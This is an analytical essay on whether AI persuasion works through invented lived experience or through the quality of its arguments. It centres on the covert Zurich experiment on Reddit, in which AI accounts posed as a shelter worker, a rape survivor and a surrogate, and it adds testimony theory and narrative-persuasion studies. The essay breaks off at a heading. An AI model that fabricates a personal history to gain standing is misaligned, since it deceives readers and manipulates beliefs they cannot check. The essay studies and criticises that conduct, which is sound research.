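# Whether Claimed Lived Experience or Argument Quality Makes AI Persuasive

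## The Reddit experiment in which AI accounts invented personal histories

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply to the text they are given. That text, called a prompt, usually contains instructions about how to behave as well as the message to answer. In experiments, messages from these models have often been about as persuasive as messages written by people, and sometimes more persuasive.

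A message can persuade because its facts and reasons are good, or because of who seems to be offering them. People may listen to someone who has worked in a prison talk about prison reform when they wouldn't listen to a stranger. Standing is the authority an audience grants a speaker because of who the speaker is or what the speaker has lived through. A language model that writes that it has worked in a prison makes a false lived-experience claim, and any standing it gains that way is fabricated. Models do sometimes make such claims, and nobody yet knows how much of their success comes from the invented biography and how much from the arguments around it.

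A covert experiment on Reddit shows why it is hard to separate the effect of claimed lived experience from that of argument quality. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that shift their view. The team did not tell anyone on the forum that AI was writing the comments. The researchers have stayed anonymous and never formally published the study, but a 2025 extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the design and main results.

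### Design and results

The team first filtered out posts that a model could not answer with knowledge from before 2024, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a difference in their results probably comes from the treatment.

In the generic condition, the model was given only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, it was also given a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all among the leading models of 2024, wrote the replies in these two conditions. For the community-aligned condition, the team further trained a version of GPT-4o on old comments that had won deltas, so that it would write like the forum's successful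 members.

The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model judged them in a knockout tournament, a researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes later. The team commented on 1,061 posts. It then dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
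|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have pushed a result. If the team ran the same study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The personalised and generic intervals overlap almost completely, and their rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points, so the study gives little reason to think that knowing about the poster helped. The gap between the personalised and human comments is much larger, at 15.3 percentage points. The personalised rate is between six and seven times the human rate.

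That gap, though, does not come from random assignment. The Zurich study randomly assigned which kind of AI comment a post received, but not whether a reply came from an AI or a person. It also had no control group randomly assigned to receive no treatment or a neutral one. The human baseline is the success rate of all human comments that replied directly to a post. The comparison between AI conditions is therefore experimental, while the comparison between AI and people, which made the headlines, is observational.

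The delta is also an odd measure of persuasion. Persuasion researchers mostly want to know a message's persuasive effect, which is the difference in attitude between people randomly assigned to receive it and people randomly assigned not to. They distinguish this from perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive people say a message is, because people can admire an essay without changing their minds. A delta falls somewhere between the two, since the poster publicly declares, yes or no, whether a reply changed their view. *Change My View?* (2026), an analysis of older threads from the same forum, points out that such a signal almost certainly misses smaller shifts.

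These posters had also asked for an argument, and people who have not asked may be much harder to persuade. In a randomised experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that worked its case into ordinary conversations for eight weeks shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's attitudes vary), while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. The r/ChangeMyView experiment is probably closer to the single conversation, because posters knew that commenters were trying to persuade them, even though they did not know that some were AI.

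### The invented people

The team's instructions let the models invent personal histories, but none of the three conditions was designed to compare comments that claimed such a history with comments that did not. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), reproduces part of a prompt from the planning documents. In that prompt, the team told the model not to lie about "facts and real events" and then said it was "allowed to make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

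The models invented personal histories, as the prompt permitted. One account, in a discussion of immigration, described a Hispanic wife, her parents' arrival from El Salvador and how her relatives vote. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a comment in which another account wrote "I work at a domestic violence shelter" before giving its opinion of arguments that set men against women, and a comment by a supposed male survivor of statutory rape. An account that opposed a ban on paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate mother. The prompt's distinction between personal history and fact is strange, because whether the author of a comment has worked in a shelter is a fact. A reader who judges the comment by that claim has been deceived, even if every statistic in the comment is correct.

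The team told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators announced it publicly on 26 April. In the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators objected that no one had consented, that accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" its ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without seeking a new review. The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They also argued, in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), that people who know they are in a persuasion test behave differently than they would with a real manipulator. Outside researchers criticised the study harshly. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated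 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado calling it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to comply with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but declined to oppose publication because it considered the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers then chose not to publish.

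### Willison's objection and other confounds

Two days after his first post, Willison questioned what the experiment had measured. He suggested that debaters who can make up personal stories, whether people or machines, may do better than those who stick to the truth about themselves. If so, the Zurich figures compare liars with mostly honest people, and it is a mistake to read them as comparing AI with humans.

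The worry is that a confound, a difference between the two groups other than the one under study, could explain the result. The AI and human comments differed both in whether a model or a person wrote them and in how free the writer was to invent. Separating these effects would require either people with the same freedom to invent or models without it, and the Zurich study had neither.

The AI accounts probably invented more than the human commenters did, though nobody has measured the difference. Humans on Reddit also write under pseudonyms, and some no doubt lie, so the human baseline must contain a few invented biographies. This weakens the objection slightly. But a person has to want to lie and has to keep the story consistent across an account's history, while the models had written permission to invent and could produce a new past for each thread.

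The groups also differed in ways unrelated to biography. A model picked each AI comment from 16 drafts in a tournament, whereas a human commenter usually writes one reply and posts it. That advantage is fair in a test of a whole persuasion system, but it means that the rates do not describe a model's ordinary output. The selection may also be relevant to Willison's point, because if the judging model rated vivid personal detail highly, it would have favoured drafts with invented lives. Checking this would require the losing drafts.

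Reply speed is a less serious problem. An account that replies within 15 minutes reaches the poster while they are still reading, whereas many people reply later. The team accounted for the time between each post and its comments and reported that its results held, but gave no figures.

The missing posts are a more serious problem. The team discarded 583 of its 1,061 posts, or 55%, because they had been deleted. If posters who dislike the replies they get are more likely to delete their posts, the surviving posts come from more persuadable people. The totals for the whole operation hint at this bias. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is about half the average rate among the 478 posts the team kept, though still nearly three times the human baseline. Some of the drop is due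 to Reddit shadow-banning 21 of the team's 34 accounts within two weeks. Those accounts could keep posting, but other users could not see their comments and so could not award them deltas. It is unclear how much of the drop this explains.

The 2.7% baseline covers every top-level human reply, including hurried ones, so it is a poor measure of what a capable human can do. The team partly addressed this by comparing the AI comments' success rates with those of individual users who had made at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the study. It classed as experts those who had already earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than 99% of all these users and 98% of the experts. The generic comments were close behind, and the community-aligned ones beat about three quarters of the experts. The comparison may have favoured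 the humans in one respect, because they could choose posts where they had something to say, while the AI accounts had less choice.

The baseline may also not have been entirely human. *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (The Atlantic, 2025) notes that the analysis assumes no other commenter was using AI. Alpert and Adams (2025) go further in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, suggesting that some of the posters were bots too, so language models may have been persuading each other. They don't estimate how many, which makes the suggestion hard to assess, but a few bots among the posters would not produce a sixfold gap.

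Later evidence shows that AI can out-persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against championship debaters and professional canvassers under controlled conditions, with cash bonuses for the experts, and the AI won. The Zurich study still leaves open why its comments won so many deltas.

### What the comments contained

Willison's explanation holds only if invented biographies were common in the comments and made them more persuasive. There is decent evidence on how common they were. After the scandal, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive's 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts and had a median length of about 226 words.

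Jaidka and Ahmed coded each comment for identity adoption, which they define as a first-person claim to a social, professional or experiential identity that serves to establish authority. They found it in 657 comments (42.9%). They separately coded the kinds of authority each comment invoked. Outside sources such as studies, laws and reports appeared in 74.8% of comments, experiential authority (claims based on direct personal experience) in 64.7%, and formal credentials in only 3.9%.

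The experiential figure is higher than the one for identity because a commenter can draw on experience, such as having met many clever plumbers, without claiming to be anyone in particular. For a model, both kinds of claim are false, so 42.9% may well understate the share of comments that relied on an invented life.

Many of the comments also mixed testimony with evidence. Experience was invoked in 64.7% of them and outside sources in 74.8%. These shares add up to 139.5%, so at least 39.5% of the comments did both. By the same reasoning, at least 17.7% both adopted an identity and referred to an outside source. A poster who gave a delta to one of these comments might have been persuaded by the shelter worker's claimed experience or by the study the shelter worker cited, and might not have been able to tell which.

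Human commenters on the forum seem to write differently from the AI accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed draw on earlier work in which most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. The AI comments had far more of both, and used outside sources more than experience. Willison's explanation requires the additional claims of experience, but the additional cited evidence would also be expected if the arguments persuaded people. The human figures come from other threads, however, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads is still needed.

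Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, assigned all the labels. To check the identity labels, the researchers reviewed 50 comments that the model had marked as containing identity claims and 50 that it had not, and found no systematic errors. This suggests there were no gross mistakes, but the check would not catch an error of a few percentage points. More importantly, the archive does not record which condition each comment came from, and the paper does not relate any of its labels to deltas. The paper therefore shows how often the accounts claimed a personal history, but not whether doing so made them more persuasive.

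The missing condition labels matter because they would show which comments used invented identities. If each condition supplied a third of the archive, the identities cannot all belong to the personalised condition, although The Decoder supposed they did. Even if every personalised comment had adopted an identity, that would cover only 33.3% of the comments. The remaining 9.6 percentage points would have to come from the other two conditions, where at least one in seven comments would have adopted an identity. If The Decoder were right, Willison's objection would be much weaker, because the generic comments would have done almost as well without inventing anybody.

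### How much the invented identities could explain

It is possible to work out how powerful the invented identities would have to be for Willison's explanation to account for the entire gap between AI and humans. Assume again that the three conditions were of equal size. The pooled AI success rate is then the average of 16.8%, 18.0% and 9.0%, which is 14.6%. Assume also that identity adoption was as common among the 478 comments in the results as it was in the archive. Now take the extreme case, in which comments without an adopted identity did no better than the average human reply and won deltas 2.7% of the time. Write r for the success rate of the comments with an adopted identity:

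14.6% = (0.429 × r) + (0.571 × 2.7%)

This gives r ≈ 30%. The AI accounts would have adopted an identity in about 205 of the 478 comments, and those comments would have received about 62 deltas, compared with about 7 for the other 273.

So the comments with an invented identity won deltas at most 30% of the time, as long as those without one did at least as well as the average human reply. If the comments without an identity won deltas 9% of the time, the rate for those with one would be 22%. If invented identities made no difference, both rates would be 14.6%. The data also don't rule out that the identities made comments less persuasive, in which case the comments without one won deltas more than 14.6% of the time.

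A 30% success rate seems unlikely for the two fifths of comments that used an invented identity. It would be eleven times the human baseline and well above the 18% rate of the personalised comments, which already outdid 99% of the forum's regular users. It would also require almost no success from the remaining comments. More likely, the comments without an invented identity also beat the average human reply, through some mix of better arguments, more sources, the tournament and careless human replies in the baseline.

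But chance variation in a sample of 478 could put the bound anywhere from about 24% to 38%. Using the broader label, which credits every comment that invoked personal experience, lowers the required rate to 21%. Starting instead from the 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments lowers it to 14%, a rate that some skilled humans on the forum do reach. At that rate, it is more plausible that fabricated standing explains most of the gap. The choice between these versions depends largely on why the full set of comments did so much worse than the 478, which nobody outside the team can establish.

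A dataset with one row for each comment, giving its text, its condition, and whether it won a delta, would replace this arithmetic with a count. The Zurich team had this data, but Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team has permanently stopped using it. An outsider with saved copies of the threads might still do part of the count by matching deltas to labels. Deltas are public, the moderators invited readers to look up the ones that the AI accounts had won, and Jaidka and Ahmed have released their dataset. No one appears to have published such an analysis. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt, because the models did not adopt identities at random. They may have posed as survivors mainly in threads about assault, where posters may award deltas more or less freely than posters in threads on lighter topics.

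## What separates a claim of experience from an argument

Someone who writes "I work in a shelter and I have seen this" gives a reader at least five things, any of which might persuade. The sentence provides the information that something has happened at least once. It hints at a narrative about particular people and events, even if the writer never tells it. It gives the writer standing on the subject of shelters. If the reader also works in a shelter, it creates an identity match, meaning that the two appear to belong to the same social group. It also suggests that a human wrote it, since software can't have worked in a shelter.

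Suppose a domestic violence shelter makes residents leave after 30 days, and someone wants to raise the limit to 90. They argue that 30 days is too short to find a home, and that people without one go back to the partner they fled. This argument could take any of the forms below, in which the details are invented.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "Shelters should allow 90 days. Thirty is too short to find a home, and people without one go back." |
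| Statistic | "Shelters should allow 90 days. At one shelter, 40 of every 100 residents who left at day 30 went back to their partner, against 15 of every 100 who left at day 90." |
| Third-person case | "Shelters should allow 90 days. Dana had to leave on day 30 with two children and no home. A week later she was back with her husband." |
| First-person case | "Shelters should allow 90 days. I had to leave on day 30 with two children and no home. A week later I was back with my husband." |
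| First-person identity, no story | "Shelters should allow 90 days. I work in one, and 30 is too short." |

The bare claim gives a reason without evidence. The statistic adds evidence and raises the message's information density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims in it, true or false. The evidence isn't conclusive, because residents who stayed for 90 days may have had more help from relatives and might have kept away from their partners anyway. That objection concerns argument quality, which is how well the reasons support the conclusion, regardless of who offers them. The objection is equally strong whether a shelter manager or a teenager posted the figures.

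The two stories describe the same events and differ in little but their pronouns. Dana's story is a narrative without a claim of lived experience, since the writer could have read about her in a newspaper. The first-person writer has been through the events, which gives them standing, and a reader who has also fled a partner may see them as one of their own. The shelter worker also has standing, but tells no story and gives little information beyond an opinion.

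Standing and identity match often come together, but they don't have to. A banker who reads the shelter worker's comment may accept that the worker knows about shelters without feeling any kinship. Another banker who wrote "I'm in finance too, and I'd raise the limit" would offer kinship but no special knowledge.

Software can also seem human without seeming to be an authority on a subject. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes a reply from Google's Gemini claiming to "experience qualia when I eat pizza" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). A reader might take the writer for a person, but not for an authority on shelters. Researchers who monitor chatbots make a similar distinction. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable chatbot behaviour, has separate criteria for an assistant that invents a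 backstory and one that fails to disclose that it is an AI to a user who seems to think it is a person. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes claims to a human biography, relationships or lived experience from claims to have consciousness, a body or emotions.

### Testimony as evidence

A person's word is often a good reason to believe something, so standing and good reasons overlap. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from what other people report. A reader who has never been inside a shelter can learn something from a person who works in one.

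The argumentation theorists Walton, Reed and Macagno gave this kind of reasoning a standard form, the argument from position to know. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, sets it out as two premises and a conclusion. With the shelter worker as the source, it runs:

- The worker is in a position to know what happens to people who leave shelters.
- The worker asserts that 30 days is too short.
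- Therefore, 30 days is too short.

Three critical questions apply to this argument: whether the worker is in a position to know if the claim is true, whether the worker is an honest and reliable source, and whether the worker really asserted it. Botting points out that the questions about position and assertion only check the two premises. The answer to the question about honesty adds information that the argument didn't contain, which makes the argument stronger or weaker.

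A doubtful reader could ask for the evidence the worker relied on, such as the shelter's records of where people went, or for the worker's history of being right about such things. If the reader can see the records, the worker's job matters much less, because the claim now rests on argument instead of the worker's standing. The philosopher Mizrahi, whom Botting is answering, likewise argues that if any expert's opinion rests on evidence, we can go to the evidence and "cut the middleman".

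Often there are no records, though, and the worker's word is the best evidence there is. How much it supports depends on how sure the worker is and how broad the claim is. Botting argues that a listener who relies on testimony should end up no surer than the speaker was. A worker who has seen residents go back gives good evidence that this happens, but weaker evidence that it happens to most of them.

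The proposal also includes a moral judgement that longer stays are worth the beds they take up. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should accept moral judgements on another person's say-so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides them into pessimists, who think something is wrong with doing so, and optimists, who think it is no more problematic than relying on people for ordinary facts. A pessimist could accept everything the worker reports about residents and still want to decide about the limit independently.

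A definition of argument quality that leaves out the speaker therefore leaves out some real evidence. Researchers still need such a definition to ask whether adding an invented shelter worker makes the same reasons more persuasive. Psychologists who vary argument quality usually make a similar separation by changing the reasons and keeping the speaker the same. But if an experiment finds that a speaker's standing persuades people, those people aren't necessarily being irrational.

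### When it is reasonable to defer

Philosophers have long argued about how much a listener needs to know about a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe the speaker unless there is a reason not to.

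Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems right to believe the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. The difficult case for non-reductionists is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, whom it seems gullible to believe merely because nothing looks wrong. The supposed shelter worker on r/ChangeMyView was more like the blogger, because people comment on that forum to win an argument, whereas a passer-by has little reason to mislead anyone about a hotel.

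Standpoint epistemology, a tradition that grew out of Marxist and feminist thought, defends lived experience as a source of knowledge. Tilton and Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* gives the tradition's two central theses, that people's social position shapes what they know and that people with little power can gain some advantage in knowledge from their position. For instance, someone who gets around a city on a mobility scooter will probably know more than other residents about which buildings have steps.

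Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, go further. They argue that when members of a marginalised group describe their experience as members, outsiders should normally defer to them. They use "defer" to mean believing something because one trusts the speaker's assurance, and treating the matter as settled unless new information comes up. They think this is reasonable when the listener justifiably believes that the speaker has more relevant expertise, has no good reason to doubt the claim, and ought to trust the assurance. In their main example, a non-binary person says, without explanation, that it is harmful to mark an all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien, and the restaurant owner should take the sign down. They also give a moral reason to defer. Disbelieving people about their own lives fails to respect them, they argue, especially when others have a history of ignoring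 them. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, extends the case to philosophers, who might have thought their work required a more critical stance.

Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, accepts the basic ideas of standpoint epistemology but objects to habitual deference. A journalist, Helen, once offered him a story she had been planning because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor, and he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor community she was imagining. She had treated his race as a proxy for an experience that neither of them had. He argues that this is typical, because whatever gets a few members of a group into newsrooms and universities also makes them unlike the members who never get in. He also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything.

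His alternative comes from Flint, Michigan, where residents complained in 2014 that their tap water was discoloured and smelled. The state's environmental department insisted that it was safe. The residents knew from experience that something was wrong, and they worked with scientists who had laboratories to get evidence that officials couldn't dismiss. They collected samples, and the tests proved that the department's report was fraudulent.

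Tilton and Toole take a middle position, that listeners should give the testimony special weight without deferring to it. Readers who give the shelter worker's view special weight still ask why the worker holds it and what happened to the residents who left. If they defer, they stop asking, and can neither defend the conclusion to anyone else nor apply it to a new case. Giving special weight without deferring seems the better policy with real people, but it offers less protection against a language model, which can invent answers to these questions as easily as it invented the job.

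### What fabrication changes

A reader who trusts a model because of experience it made up may still be reasoning well from a false premise. The shelter account on Reddit appeared to know more about shelters than most of its readers, gave no obvious sign of lying, and wrote as though it could vouch for what it said, so it was sensible to trust it on those grounds.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a 30-day shelter stay is too short for most residents. Suppose also that a real shelter worker would call it too short 80% of the time if it was, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. A reader who hears this from a real worker should raise the probability from 50% to 80%. But a model instructed to argue for longer stays will produce the same claim whether or not it is true, so the claim should leave the reader at 50%. A reader who mistakes the model for a worker will still go to 80%,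 a rise of 30 percentage points based on an observation nobody made.

The sentence might still be accurate, because models learn from text that includes accounts by people who have lived or worked in shelters. In that case, the model could present the claim as something like hearsay and cite those accounts. Inventing a witness makes second-hand knowledge look first-hand, and makes it seem that one more person has seen the problem.

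A model can deceive in the other forms too. Dana and the 40 residents in every 100 who went back are invented, so presenting either as fact would mislead readers. But a reader can ask where a figure comes from and look it up, while the claimed occupation of an anonymous poster is almost impossible to check.

A biography can affect readers even if they don't believe it. Pearlman and Williams distinguish believing testimony from acting on it. They imagine a friend who says that a teacher once molested her, but who has lied about a related matter before. They think it would be a mistake simply to believe her, but also wrong not to comfort her, because the story may well be true. Similarly, a poster on r/ChangeMyView who half doubted a supposed rape survivor might have dropped an objection out of tact without changing their mind, and a researcher who looked only at the replies could mistake this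 for persuasion.

### How much of the effect standing explains

Let Y(a,s) be the average attitude to the 90-day limit, on a scale from 0 to 100, in a group that researchers have chosen at random to receive one version of the message. The value of a is 1 if the message includes the argument and 0 if it doesn't. The value of s is 1 if the writer has standing through a claim of experience and 0 if not. Suppose that the four groups came out like this:

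| | No standing (s = 0) | Standing (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No argument (a = 0) | 50 (no message) | 52 |
| Argument (a = 1) | 58 | 63 |

The persuasive effect of the full message is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), which is 63 − 50 = 13 points. The contribution of standing to those 13 points depends on whether it comes before or after the argument:

Standing added first: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 52 − 50 = 2

Standing added last: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = 63 − 58 = 5

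The answers differ because standing and argument interact. Separately, standing adds 2 points and argument adds 8, but together they add 13. The extra 3 points may arise because people read the reasons more carefully when they think a shelter worker wrote them.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin met the same difficulty with genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, no one can say how much of a single result each cause produced.

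The total can still be divided by convention. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Shapley decomposition to economists. This method averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could enter. Two factors have two possible orders, so standing gets (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 points, or 27% of 13, and the argument gets (8 + 11) / 2 = 9.5 points, or 73%. These shares add up to the total only because the method splits the 3 extra points equally between standing and argument. The equal split is a rule of fairness, and the experiment provides no evidence for it.

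It is usually better to choose the number based on the decision it will inform. If a developer stopped a model from inventing a life but left its argument in place, the persuasive effect would fall by 5 points, or 38%. The model might then write a better argument to compensate, which these numbers ignore. Removing the argument and leaving the invented job would reduce the effect by 11 points, or 85%. The two percentages add up to 123%, so they can't both be shares of one whole.

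A single share would make sense if there were no interaction. If the full message had produced an average of 60, standing would have added 2 points in either order, or 20% of a 10-point effect. Even then, the figure would apply only to one argument and one audience. Readers who distrust people who work in shelters might shift in the opposite direction after learning the writer's job. Lewontin likewise objects that the results of the analysis of variance, a statistical method geneticists use to divide up differences between individuals, depend on the population under study.

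Some of the 2-point movement could come from learning that anybody wants a higher limit. A shelter worker who gives no reasons still says which side they are on, while people who receive no message don't hear that.

### Four premises

To say that claimed lived experience explains much of AI's persuasive success is to accept four premises:

1. Models claim lived experience when their instructions allow it.
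2. Audiences believe those claims.
3. A claim that people believe moves their attitudes further than the same argument does without it.
4. That addition is large relative to the whole persuasive effect.

Premise 3 requires Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) to be greater than zero, and premise 4 requires this difference to be a large part of Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

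The Reddit archive is good evidence that models will claim experience when permitted to. They also do it in conversation. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, found that when the conversation invited a model to share something about itself, it made up a backstory on about 40% of turns, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. Models may seldom do this uninvited. Chen could remove the behaviour with a single instruction, and the detectors that Akpinar and colleagues ran on existing collections of conversations flagged claims of human experience among the least often of the behaviours they covered. This limits the extent of the problem but does not contradict the premise, which concerns models that have permission.

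Readers may not believe an AI's claim of experience. If they suspect that the writer is a machine, they may accept its facts but reject what it says about its own life. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) describes a similar split, in which people treat an AI's factual statements as testimony but dismiss its reports of its inner states. Covert accounts that pass as human avoid that suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from social psychology that people are poor at spotting false testimony, along with work that argues the opposite.

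A sceptic of premise 3 can reply that a biography usually adds a story and new information, so the extra shift in opinion may have little to do with standing. The shelter worker's one-line comment avoids most of this problem, but few persuaders, human or machine, would write only one line. Comparing Dana's story with the first-person version also helps, although changing the pronouns affects identity match and the impression of a human speaker as well as standing.

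Premise 4 would be false if a model with good facts and reasons persuaded people nearly as well without claiming experiences it never had. Such claims could then have a real effect and still be a poor explanation of why AI persuades.

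## Personal stories and statistics as means of persuasion

When an AI model invents a personal experience, it can give its message both a story and the credibility of someone who lived through it. If stories change minds no matter who tells them, the model gains little by claiming the experience as its own, because it could tell the same story about somebody else.

### How stories change beliefs

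Psychologists have three main explanations for why stories persuade. The first is transportation, which means being absorbed in a story, with attention, mental images and feelings all focused on its events. The second is identification, in which the reader takes on a character's point of view. This differs from identity match, because a reader can identify with a character who belongs to none of the reader's groups. The third is that readers argue back less. A story often implies its conclusion, and absorbed readers have little wish to stop and dispute it. Appel and Maleckar add that the memories a story brings to mind tend to agree with it.

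Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a way to measure transportation. Readers rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", for a total score between 15 and 105. In the first three experiments, students read a true story, adapted from a bestseller, about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then answered questions about beliefs the story implies but never states, including how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised.

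Students who were more absorbed than average held beliefs modestly closer to those the story implied. In the largest of the three experiments, with 274 students, the more absorbed half scored 11.56 on an index of how common they thought violence was, about a third of a standard deviation higher than the 10.78 scored by the less absorbed half. The more absorbed students also liked Katie and her older sibling more, but liking the characters could explain the link between absorption and belief on only one of the four measures. Because liking is only part of identification, this is weak evidence against identification as the explanation.

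To study counter-arguing, Green and Brock asked 69 students to reread the story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed readers drew about 4 circles on average and the less absorbed about 10. Absorption may have made readers less critical, but a reader who finds a story implausible will also struggle to become absorbed in it. The same ambiguity affects *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a later study of 152 students, in which the more absorbed readers found the story more realistic.

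Green and Brock's fourth experiment got around this problem by changing how absorbed people were. Some of the 258 students looked for words too hard for a fourth-grader while reading a story about a boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe. Their average transportation score was 59.0, against 63.8 for students who read normally, and their beliefs were further from those the story implied. The task could have made them miss the point of the story, but in an earlier experiment it had not harmed students' memory of the plot. Absorption therefore probably causes some of the change in belief.

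### The same story as fact and as fiction

Green and Brock also varied the stated source of the murder story. They told some students that it was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told a further group that it was a doctor's dream. The label generally did not affect how absorbed people became or what they believed afterwards.

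This result is less secure than it sounds, because many readers forgot the label or never took it in. When later asked whether the story was true, 32 of 97 students in the first experiment, 25 of 69 in the second and 91 of 274 in the third answered wrongly or didn't know. Among those who answered correctly, the label sometimes did matter. In the second experiment, readers who knew the story was labelled true were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients than readers who knew it was labelled fiction, averaging 95.7 and 84.5. The third experiment found a similar gap between fact and fiction that just missed statistical significance, but readers of the story labelled a dream scored almost as high as readers of the story labelled news. In the first experiment, the only difference was in the opposite direction. In the fourth, Green and Brock had students confirm that they understood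 the source before reading, and still concluded that labels generally had no effect.

A story can probably influence beliefs even when no real witness is telling it. Readers who knew the murder story was fiction held beliefs that, on most measures, did not differ reliably from those of readers who knew it as news. If a model presented the events of an invented biography as an openly made-up example, some of their effect would therefore probably remain.

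Readers may still object when they discover that a biography was false. People willingly accept a fictional world because they enjoy it, but Green and Brock suggest they would be unlikely to indulge an advertiser they know is making false claims. A poster on r/ChangeMyView who learned that the shelter worker was a language model would be in much the same position as the advertiser's audience. The murder story also had no speaker arguing for a policy, so the experiments could not test whether a speaker's own experience adds anything to a story.

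### Stories against statistics

In many experiments, researchers have given some people a story and others a statistic in support of the same claim. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies, show that statistics influence beliefs slightly more than stories do. Allen and Preiss (1997), in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis*, found an advantage for statistics equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more.

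Stories persuade, though statistics often persuade slightly more. *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled studies of the effect of stories, whether or not those studies compared stories with statistics. It found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though few of the studies measured behaviour. These correspond to effects of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 standard deviations.

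Whether stories or statistics persuade more seems to depend on the subject. In *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, as they tend to be when an issue involves a severe threat, their health or themselves. Statistics had more influence when engagement was low. If so, a story should help an argument about shelters for abused women more than it helps an argument about the tax treatment of pensions. The AI accounts on Reddit commented on both kinds of subject, so a single figure for how much their stories helped would hide a good deal of variation.

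These averages don't measure how much more persuasive speakers become by claiming lived experience, because a "narrative" in this research may be the speaker's own history, someone else's or fiction. The stories also often differ from the statistics in vividness and length as well as form.

### Personal experience and respect

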